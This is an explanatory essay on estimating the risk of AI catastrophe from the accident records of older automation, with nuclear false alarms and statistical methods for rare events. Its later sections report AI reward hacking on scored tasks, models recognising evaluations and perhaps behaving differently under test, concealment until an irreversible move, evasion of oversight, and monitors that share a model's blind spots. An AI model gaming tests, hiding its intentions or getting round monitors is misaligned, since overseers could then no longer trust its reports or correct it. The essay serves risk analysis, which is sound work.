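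The main protection against false alarms was human doubt, and people had only minutes to act on it. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine would take less. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In 1979 the US added an option to its war plan to launch missiles before the incoming ones landed. Odom argued against relying on it because warning systems were "just not good enough", according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. Launching on warning would remove the chance to wait and see whether anything exploded, the only completely reliable test of an alarm.

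People who studied the alarms disagreed about how dangerous they had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and many more steps were needed between starting bomber engines and an attack. Five years later, GAO testified to Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms as examples of normal accidents, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with one of the alarms.

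Sagan's argument is more useful for estimating risk, because the chance that people reject a false alarm depends on what else is happening. All the American alarms in the table came in peacetime, so the fact that people rejected every one is weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis. Late 1983 was closer to a crisis. A US intelligence review from 1990 concluded that Washington may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" that year. The review remained secret until 2015, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Models that use false alarms to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war must include the chance that people fail to reject one, which can't be estimated from the number of alarms alone.

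Too much doubt about warnings would also be dangerous. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to make officers ignore a real warning. Designers of warning systems have to choose how readily the systems raise an alarm, as Patriot's engineers had to choose how broadly to define a missile. In both cases, reducing false alarms increases the risk of missing a real attack.

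## Calculating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

None of the four automation records contains an accident that killed 1% of humanity, so the observed rate of such catastrophes is zero. Zero is a poor estimate of the true rate because it would be the same after one safe year as after a thousand. A better estimate can use the length of the safe record, the sizes of smaller accidents, or the number of near misses.

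### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a long safe record becomes, so one can work out how large p would have to be for the record to have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

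p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not happened in n trials, the rule of three gives about 3/n as the upper bound on its probability, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, as long as they have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can say that the risk is probably below 3%. After only 10 operations, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

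The same reasoning works for exposure measured in hours or miles. If events arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in E units of exposure is e^(−λE), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/E. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 90 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore need to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower, and 2.65 billion to show that its rate was less than a tenth as high. Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week in March 2026. At that pace, 2.65 billion miles would take nearly 13 years, and the company would change its software many times before then.

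People often misread the bound as an estimate of the risk. An operation that cannot cause a certain complication would still have a bound of 3% after 100 patients. A short safe record produces a high bound whether or not the activity is dangerous, so a high bound is not evidence of danger.

### Averages and priors

Someone deciding how much to spend on a precaution needs an average probability, not a bound. Bayesian statistics provides one, but the calculation has to start from a prior, which is a distribution showing how plausible each value of p was before the trials. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Multiplying this by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n safe trials, gives another Beta distribution with β + n in place of β. Its mean is α/(α + β + n). If α and β are both 0.5, a common choice for someone who knows little about p,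 the mean is

0.5/(n + 1).

If α and β are both 1, every value of p is equally plausible at the start, and the mean is 1/(n + 2).

| Safe trials | 95% bound, 3/n | Mean, Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | Mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 0.98% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Both priors are supposed to represent ignorance, but one gives twice the probability of the other. As long as no events occur, the ratio stays near two however large n becomes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point and recommends a prior based on what the forecaster knows. It also warns that using the 95% bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations.

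*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that when a catastrophe requires several failures, multiplying the upper bounds on their probabilities compounds the pessimism of each bound. Suppose two independent safeguards would both have to fail, and each has worked 100 times out of 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.03 × 0.03, or 9 in 10,000. Multiplying the two means from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives about 0.25 in 10,000. The bound is six times the mean for one safeguard and 37 times the mean for two. A forecaster who used bounds throughout a long calculation would end up with a probability much higher than the one they actually believed.

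A surgeon can estimate the risk of a complication that has never happened by using an informative prior based on similar operations. For AI, people disagree about the prior, and the safe record is too short to settle the disagreement. Someone with good reason to think the yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000 will barely change that estimate after 50 safe years, because 50 safe years are likely whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

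### The choice of unit

The rule of three also requires the estimator to decide what counts as a trial. Two illustrative calculations show how much this matters.

One calculation uses the class-year as its unit, meaning one class of automation in use for one year. Industrial robots, trading algorithms, autopilots, and military defence and warning systems have each existed for around fifty years, which makes about 200 class-years without a catastrophe. For a new class such as AI agents, the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe is then 3/200, or 1.5% a year.

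The other calculation uses the robot-year as its unit. Assume that the world's robots have accumulated 6.5 million robot-years without a catastrophe. This is a made-up figure, a little less than twice the estimate for the United States in 1992–2017. The bound is 3/6,500,000, or about 5 in 10 million per robot-year. If a million AI agents each carried that risk, the bound for all of them together would be 0.46 catastrophes a year, or a 37% chance of at least one.

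| Unit | Safe exposure (illustrative) | Bound per unit | Bound for a year with a million AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-year | 200 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| Robot-year | 6.5 million | about 5 in 10 million | 0.46 |

The two bounds for AI differ by a factor of about 30. With 10 million agents, the factor would be about 300. The bounds would be equal with 32,500 agents, which is the average number of robots in a class-year (6.5 million divided by 200). With more agents than that, the per-machine bound is higher.

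The right unit depends on how the danger arises. A robot-year is suitable if each machine has a small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe, as each robot arm has of crushing a technician. A class-year is suitable if the danger comes from the technology existing at all, regardless of how many copies are running. AI agents probably fall between these cases. Copies of one model share the same faults, just as every 737 MAX had the same MCAS flight-control software, so a million agents running on ten models may be closer to ten trials than to a million. But more copies also mean more situations in which a shared fault could appear. An estimator could instead count the years each distinct design was in use, but nobody has published that total for past automation.

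A safe year also counts as a trial only if a catastrophe could have happened in it. No robot arm could have killed 80 million people, so 6.5 million robot-years without such a catastrophe provide no information about machines that could cause one. The same is true of airliners, and largely true of trading algorithms. Of the four classes, only missile warning systems had a plausible route to a catastrophe, and their fifty years without one give an upper bound of 6% a year. Dropping the irrelevant evidence makes the bound four times as high because less evidence remains, so the increase doesn't show that AI is more dangerous.

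### How long a test would have to run

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem when computers took over the flight controls. A standard requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

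By the rule of three, a system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it meets the requirement of at most one failure per billion hours. A single copy would need about 340,000 years. All the world's commercial jets, running the same software, would together need roughly forty years at 2025 traffic levels, assuming an average flight of two hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian statistics. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

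t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run safely for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running safely for another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running safely for another million. It must already have run safely for a billion hours to have an even chance of doing so for another billion. Even then, this prior gives only a 63% probability that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. The probability reaches 95% after 3 billion hours without a failure, which agrees with the rule of three.

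In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who both worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to see a single failure when testing a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy of the system would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they doubted that anyone could afford more than ten.

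Other kinds of evidence, such as confidence in the designers, only partly make up for the lack of a long test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that has passed a 1,000-hour test. An observer will conclude that it meets the requirement only if they already thought, before the test, that it had a nearly 50% chance of running that long, so the test contributes almost nothing.

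A company's past success is also weak evidence that its next system will meet its requirement. If a design method has produced n systems that all met the requirement, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes, the chance that the next system won't meet it is still 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

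Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one set of test data for a command and control system, the average time between failures was about 289 time units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. This was less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out statistically is to start the testing again from zero.

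Airliners with fly-by-wire controls went on to have the lowest fatal accident rate of any generation of jets, but nobody could have demonstrated this beforehand. Regulators did not try to, and instead certified the software on the basis of good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that safety depends less on the software. Under UK nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection.

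Computers have become much cheaper since 1993, and engineers can now run very long tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has shifted the limits, and say they never set a fixed numerical limit. But they argue that the main doubts are now about the test itself, including whether the simulation matches real use and whether the program that checks the answers can detect a wrong one.

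A million copies of an AI agent running around the clock would accumulate 3 billion hours in 125 days, so getting enough test hours is no longer the obstacle it was for aircraft. But a million agents with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would have nearly nine failures a year. To show that a fleet of that size causes fewer than one catastrophe per thousand years, a company would have to run the whole fleet for 3,000 years without a catastrophe. This also assumes that the agents behave the same way in the test as they would in use.

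### Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards

Nobody can test for a billion hours, so engineers often combine safeguards and multiply their failure rates. If three computers run separately written programs and vote on each answer, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two programs fail together. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about

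3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

Engineers can measure a rate of one in a million, so this appears to avoid the need for impossible tests.

Butler and Finelli argue that the calculation replaces the original problem with the problem of showing that failures are independent. They describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, even if they never speak to each other.

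Such a correlation can be practically impossible to discover in a reliable system. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate of joint failures is one in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher. A hundred-year test, which lasts about 876,000 hours, would have less than a 10% chance of revealing even one. Engineers who saw none could easily conclude that the failures were independent.

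An estimate of AI risk that multiplies together the chances of several safeguards failing assumes that the failures are independent. But an AI agent may share blind spots with a monitor that is a copy of the same model. The officers who rejected the alarms of June 1980, by contrast, could check sensor data that had bypassed the faulty computer. Without evidence of independence, an estimator shouldn't assume that two safeguards together are much better than the stronger one alone.

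### Extrapolating from small accidents to large ones

A different approach uses the sizes of accidents that have happened. In many kinds of disaster, large events are rarer than small ones in a regular way, which a power law describes:

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−a).

Here X is the number of deaths in one accident, x_min is the smallest number of deaths included, and a is the tail exponent, which sets how fast the frequency falls as severity rises. Doubling the number of deaths halves the probability of exceeding it when a is 1, but reduces that probability by only 29% when a is 0.5. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line, and the estimator fits this line to small accidents and extends it to catastrophes.

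The results depend heavily on a. The table gives the chance that an accident that has killed one person will go on to kill 80 million, the threshold for an AI catastrophe, or 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.

| Tail exponent a | Chance of exceeding 80 million deaths | Chance of reaching 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 27 million |
| 1 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8 billion |

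If AI systems had 100 fatal accidents a year (an invented number), an exponent of 0.5 would imply about a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and an exponent of 1 would imply about a 1 in 800,000 chance.

Over such a long extrapolation, every increase of 0.1 in a makes extinction about ten times less likely, so the estimator needs to know a very precisely. The usual estimate of a from k accidents is

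a = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min),

where xᵢ is the number of deaths in each accident. Its standard error is about a/√k. With 50 accidents and an estimate of 0.75, the 95% range for a is roughly 0.54 to 0.96. The corresponding chances of reaching 8 billion deaths run from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 3 billion, even if the power law is exactly right.

With fewer accidents, the estimate can depend on a single case, as it does in the air defence record. Of the two Patriot shootings in 2003, one killed two people and the other killed one, while the Vincennes killed 290. Putting all three into the formula gives an exponent of 0.47, which would mean that about 1 in 5,000 such accidents kills more than 80 million people. Leaving out the Vincennes, which is arguably not an automation error, gives an exponent of 2.9 and a chance below 1 in 10²². The formula is crude for such small numbers of deaths, but refining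 it would not make the estimate reliable when removing one case changes it this much.

### Physical limits on severity

A power law has no maximum, so it assigns some probability to accidents larger than a machine could physically cause. Robots kill about 1.6 people a year in the US. Applying an exponent of 0.5 to that rate predicts that a robot will kill more than 80 million people in one accident about once in 5,600 years. The true probability is zero because a robot arm can only reach people near it, however well the power law fits smaller accidents.

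Such a limit may not be detectable in the accident data. Suppose an exponent of 0.75 describes a class of accidents up to 1,000 deaths, and a physical limit prevents any accident from killing more. Even without that limit, a record of 50 accidents would contain, on average, only 0.28 with more than 1,000 deaths. About three-quarters of such records would contain none, so they would look the same with or without the limit, and an estimator would have to learn about it from engineering.

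Extrapolation can also make a catastrophe look too unlikely. The American missile warning errors described earlier killed nobody, so a line fitted to the harm they did would predict that future errors will be harmless too. But if leaders had believed a false alarm, the death toll could have jumped from zero to hundreds of millions. The danger depended on the chance that leaders would decide to launch, which can't be estimated from the harm done by alarms they rejected.

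Even a good fit to small events may not hold beyond them. Sub-second price jumps in US shares, for example, did not follow the power law that fitted longer ones. Extrapolating from small accidents to large ones is reasonable when both come from the same process and nothing limits their growth between the two sizes. For AI, an estimator would have to argue that an agent's minor failures could grow into a catastrophe through more of the same behaviour, such as spreading to more computers. If a catastrophe would require something different, such as an agent deliberately hiding its behaviour until it could no longer be stopped, data on minor failures could be irrelevant even if the fit were perfect.

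### Near misses and accidental nuclear war

The near-miss method begins with events that could have led to a catastrophe and estimates how likely each was to do so. In its simplest form,

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss escalates.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed application to a warning system. It estimates the yearly probability of an inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

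They follow a false alarm through the levels of the American warning procedure: officers have to promote it from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference, where the president has to order a launch. Russia's procedure is less well known, and they assume that it works in much the same way. During a crisis they add a second route, in which an alarm from a single type of sensor is enough if nobody can explain it in time. If alarms take an average of y minutes to resolve and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

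e^(−w/y).

With typical values of 3.5 minutes for y and 16 minutes for w, the chance is about 1%. But a missile from a nearby submarine might leave Russian leaders effectively no time, in which case the chance is 100%.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US figures for 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None in four of the years, two in each of the other three | US figures for 1977–1983 |
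| Chance that a US–Russian crisis begins | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | Mainly the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch, in calm times | One-third on average | One case, in 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch, in a crisis | One-half on average | No cases |

The model also includes nuclear terrorism that one side mistakes for an attack by the other, but this adds little to the total. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues gave each a range of values, drew from the ranges at random 10,000 times, and calculated the risk for each draw.

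The mean result was a 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year, and the median was 0.9%. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7%. The mean fell to 1% in a second version, which assumed that leaders never believe an alarm in calm times. About half of the risk therefore came from crises, even though the inputs imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis per year.

### The weakest input

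Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest assumption concerns whether leaders would decide to launch. They know of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered launching because of a false warning. In 1995, Russia's warning system registered a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine, and Russian leaders chose not to respond. With a uniform prior, one case without a launch gives a mean probability of 1/3 that leaders would launch next time. They had no such cases during a crisis, so the mean there is that of the prior, 1/2.

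These fractions reflect ignorance about what a president would do. Someone who thinks a president would wait for the first explosion in 99 cases out of 100 should use 1% instead of 33%, which would cut the risk from calm periods by a factor of about 30. The rule of three barely narrows the estimate, because the exact 95% upper bound after a single safe trial is 95%.

Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the absence of nuclear war between 1975 and 2012. Thirty-seven years without one give an upper bound of 8% a year, and their means of 1% and 2% are well below it. This test is easy to pass, because even at 2% a year there would be a 47% chance of 37 years without a war, and at 1% a 69% chance.

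A more revealing comparison is with the estimate one would get without any model. Thirty-seven safe years and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior give a mean of 0.5/38, or 1.3% a year, between the two means from the model. There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Suppose there were N near misses in T years and none escalated. With the same prior, the estimated rate of catastrophes is

(N/T) × 0.5/(N + 1) ≈ 0.5/T.

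Counting near misses adds almost nothing to counting the years without a catastrophe if the chance of escalation is estimated only from those near misses. Each near miss raises the estimated frequency of danger, but each one that people stopped also lowers the estimated chance that the next will escalate, so the number of near misses almost cancels out of the estimate.

Part of this effect appears in the model. Barrett and colleagues use the number of alarms that officers did not promote to estimate the chance that they will promote one, so halving the alarm rate raises that estimate and reduces the risk by less than half. This method also makes some gaps in the data less serious. William Odom's memo of June 1978, described in the section on warning systems, reports the third threat assessment conference of that year, while the figures in the model never exceed two a year. Adding the missing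 conferences would raise the alarm rate but lower the estimated chance of promotion, so the calm-period risk would hardly change.

Some of the model's errors would not cancel out. NORAD stopped publishing its alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so the model uses rates from around 1980 for the present day. Barrett and colleagues treat alarms as independent of crises, but military exercises and movements in a crisis could cause more alarms just when leaders are most likely to believe them. They expect their treatment of rare failures to overestimate some probabilities, while the routes to war that they left out would make the total too low. Martin Hellman had earlier used a different method to estimate the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from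 Hellman.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating absolute risk. If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to resolve an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the median risk. The unknown launch probability affects the risk both with and without these measures, so it matters less to the comparison.

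For AI, a count of incidents, which is growing, could supply the first part of the near-miss formula. The chance that an incident escalates, which corresponds to the president's decision, would need separate evidence, such as tests of whether operators can shut down an agent that resists. Without that evidence, an estimator who counted thousands of contained incidents would learn little more about the chance of a catastrophe than from counting the years without one.

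## The case that goal-directed learned systems break the reference class

Every calculation so far has relied on the assumption that AI systems are similar enough to older machines for the same accident rates to apply. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe reject this assumption. They argue that goal-directed learned systems can fail in ways the old rates don't measure, so a low accident rate for robots or airliners is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

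### Failures caused by intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) was an early attempt to separate AI failures from other machine accidents. It defines an AI failure as a mistake produced by the intelligence a system was supposed to have, and lists 16 from 1959 to 2016. It excludes deaths caused by industrial robots and ordinary software, because the machine's intelligence did not cause them.

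The list doesn't follow this rule consistently. It includes the Flash Crash of 2010, although the algorithm behind the large sale that day followed a fixed 9% rule. It also includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and a 2015 accident in which a factory robot killed a man. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that, on the broadest definition, any program with an "if statement" is AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

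Three years later, Scott and Yampolskiy's *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) counted robot deaths as AI failures, including a 1984 case that appears to be the Michigan accident. It uses a wide definition because people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it works. This is reasonable for a catalogue of ways to fail, but most of Layne's 41 robot deaths would then count under the 2019 criteria despite being excluded by Yampolskiy's 2016 criteria.

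Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see an exponential trend in their list, since ten of the 16 failures date from 2015 or 2016. But they list only the first example of each kind of failure, and they have no figures for how many AI systems were in use. The failures also vary widely in severity, from a lost game of Go to a fatal car crash. They generalise that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. This is true of any machine with a failure rate above zero, and it doesn't help estimate that rate.

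Their argument for a break with the past is about severity. They expect failures of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to be about as serious as computer security breaches. But they argue that if a superintelligent system failed, everyone could die and there would be no second chance. Someone who accepts this could still use the historical record to estimate how often ordinary failures happen.

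### Designed and learned systems

Investigators can check how a system acquired its behaviour more easily than whether intelligence caused an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates learned systems from designed ones in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Engineers who train a neural network choose the data and a measure of success, but the training process sets the numbers that determine its behaviour. The FAA's established methods depend on someone being able to explain why a system behaves as it does, so the agency wants new methods for learned systems.

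Regulators certified fly-by-wire software on the basis of good development practice because no test could run long enough to prove it safe. Much of that substitute evidence is also missing for learned systems. An engineer can review how a network was trained and still not know what it will do in an unusual situation.

The FAA also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. A regulator can test and approve a fixed version, but if the system keeps changing, the version that passed may no longer be the one in use a month later. The FAA still plans to learn from experience, beginning with uses where failure would do little harm and applying the lessons to more critical ones. This will work only if engineers can learn something about large failures from small ones.

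### Drawing from the same barrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that past cases can teach this much about advanced AI. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he accepts the outside view for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. A forecaster who uses that answer is relying on many past cases produced by much the same process. Yudkowsky compares the new case to another ball drawn from the same barrel. He requires the new case to differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

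Yudkowsky was criticizing a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated AI as the next in a series of jumps in growth. In Hanson's figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years in the hunting era and every 860 years in the farming era, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a new era with a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that these transitions differed too much from one another and from AI to support a forecast. If he had to choose a reference class, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. But he preferred to reason about causes, even if that meant accepting vague predictions.

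Hanson answered in the comments that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum. He said both use abstractions, and forecasters should ask how well grounded those are. He wanted to see how well people had predicted with abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improvement" before. That is fair, because a causal argument can be wrong for years before anyone finds out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career.

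Yudkowsky's test gives an unclear answer for the automation record because the old cases differ so much from each other. A robot arm that can crush one technician has little in common with a warning computer that could contribute to a nuclear war, and a trading algorithm arguably resembles an AI agent more than it resembles a robot arm. The four records never formed a single reference class, so it is better to ask which statistical assumptions fail for AI and which estimates depend on them.

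### Six differences

The fullest recent case that these systems break the reference class is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their thesis, which the review *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider* quotes in full, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) with methods and understanding like today's.

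Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use engineering disasters, including failed space probes, to show how projects go wrong rather than to calculate how often they do. This is consistent with rejecting base rates, although a reader can still ask how often similar projects succeeded. By most counts, about half of all missions to Mars have failed, which is a high failure rate but far from certain failure.

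Their argument and related ones rely on six differences between goal-directed learned systems and older automation. Each difference would invalidate an assumption behind the calculations in earlier sections.

| Claimed difference | Assumption it would break |
|---|---|
| The system searches for gaps in safeguards | Safeguards fail at random |
| It behaves differently when it recognises a test | Tests represent real use |
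| It runs as many identical copies | Failures are independent |
| Its capabilities grow quickly | The accident rate is stable |
| It can act almost anywhere | Something limits the severity |
| Nobody can repair the first serious failure | People learn from accidents |

### Searching for gaps in safeguards

A gap in a robot arm's fence leads to harm only when a person and the arm happen to be in the wrong place together, because the arm doesn't search for gaps. A system that searches for ways to reach its objective may find the gap because going through it helps reach that objective.

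Yampolskiy and Spellchecker give examples from simple learning programs. One rode a simulated bicycle in circles around its target, another paused a game to avoid losing, and a third kept touching a football to collect credit for possession. In each case the programmers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted.

Recent systems do this in more complicated settings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited scoring flaws in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%). METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see how they were scored.

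Suppose that one in 10,000 possible courses of action gets past a safeguard. A machine that picks one course at random will rarely get past, but a system that tries 10,000 courses has a 63% chance of finding one that works. If a second, independent safeguard has the same weakness, the random machine has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting past both, while a system that can work on the safeguards one at a time has a chance of about 40%. Multiplying failure rates measured on machines that don't search would therefore badly underestimate the risk from a system that does.

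However, the older record already includes some search by people. Workers found ways around fences to clear jams, and computer security has dealt for decades with attackers who look for weaknesses. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker recommend borrowing its methods. Failures found by search can also have a measurable frequency, as METR's figures show. But the same model's rate varied by a factor of 43 between two sets of tasks, so a rate measured in one setting may not apply to another. An estimator could still use the rate at which machines attempt something unwanted, but the record gives much weaker grounds for assuming that several safeguards will stop them.

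### Behaviour that changes when a test is recognised

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable AI, unlike an aircraft engine, might behave differently when it is being watched. They give the example of a co-worker named Bob, who is made mock dictator of a town to test whether he should be dictator of a country. His good behaviour in the town would show little, because he would know that the townspeople could still remove him. Their online supplement, reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, adds that researchers could try to simulate a real opportunity to take power. But to know whether the simulation was convincing, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and that theory would itself be untested.

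Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured part of this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance of rating a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently when they do. AI systems have evaded their operators' oversight in some other experiments and in some of the agent incidents of 2026.

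The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate. Suppose a system recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − q) tests provide information, so the upper bound on its failure rate becomes

3 / [n(1 − q)].

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. This assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognised 90% of the tests as tests, it may have behaved differently in them, so only the other 300 are reliable evidence and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in use.

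Programmed automation has also behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers had found the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and regulators can also monitor AI systems in real use.

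Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated on emissions tests, so someone knew about it and investigators could find the code. Training could produce similar behaviour in a learned system without any engineer intending it or knowing where to look. Monitoring real use would still reveal the behaviour if it happened often and did little harm each time, but it would not help against a system that behaved well until it could do something irreversible.

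An alignment researcher in the discussion of the *Non-review* finds that last possibility very unlikely. The researcher argues that there will be many generations of Bobs doing progressively more important jobs, rather than one Bob who goes straight from a town to a country. For the worst case, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. This is a good argument against perfect concealment by today's error-prone systems, but it is weaker against a system that forms the intention only once the opportunity is real, because the earlier Bobs would have had nothing to hide.

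### Identical copies

Copies of an AI model have the same weights (the numbers set by training) and therefore the same faults. Treating their failures as independent can make a dangerous system look safe.

Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day and the danger is obvious within a week. If one shared trigger makes them all fail together, all 1,000 fail on about one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. The first 30 days then have a 74% chance of passing without a failure. An estimator who treated those 30,000 failure-free machine-days as independent would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.01% per machine-day, a hundred times lower than the true rate.

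Using models from different companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A company that uses another firm's model as a monitor should therefore expect it to share some of its own model's blind spots.

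But earlier automation also had shared faults, as the 737 MAX shows. Counting designs instead of machines accounts for identical copies, as in the class-year calculation. One repair can also fix every copy, as it did for the MAX. The statistical problem is the same for AI models, although they may have far more copies than the MAX had aircraft, and those copies may do a wider range of work.

### Rapid growth in capability

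The formula for a yearly probability works only if the accident rate is stable. Robot deaths per robot-year took about fifteen years to halve, so an estimate from data a few years old would still have been fairly accurate, but AI systems change much faster.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly software work. A longer time horizon doesn't by itself mean more accidents, but people give the newer system longer jobs with fewer checks as a result, so last year's accident rate comes from a different kind of use.

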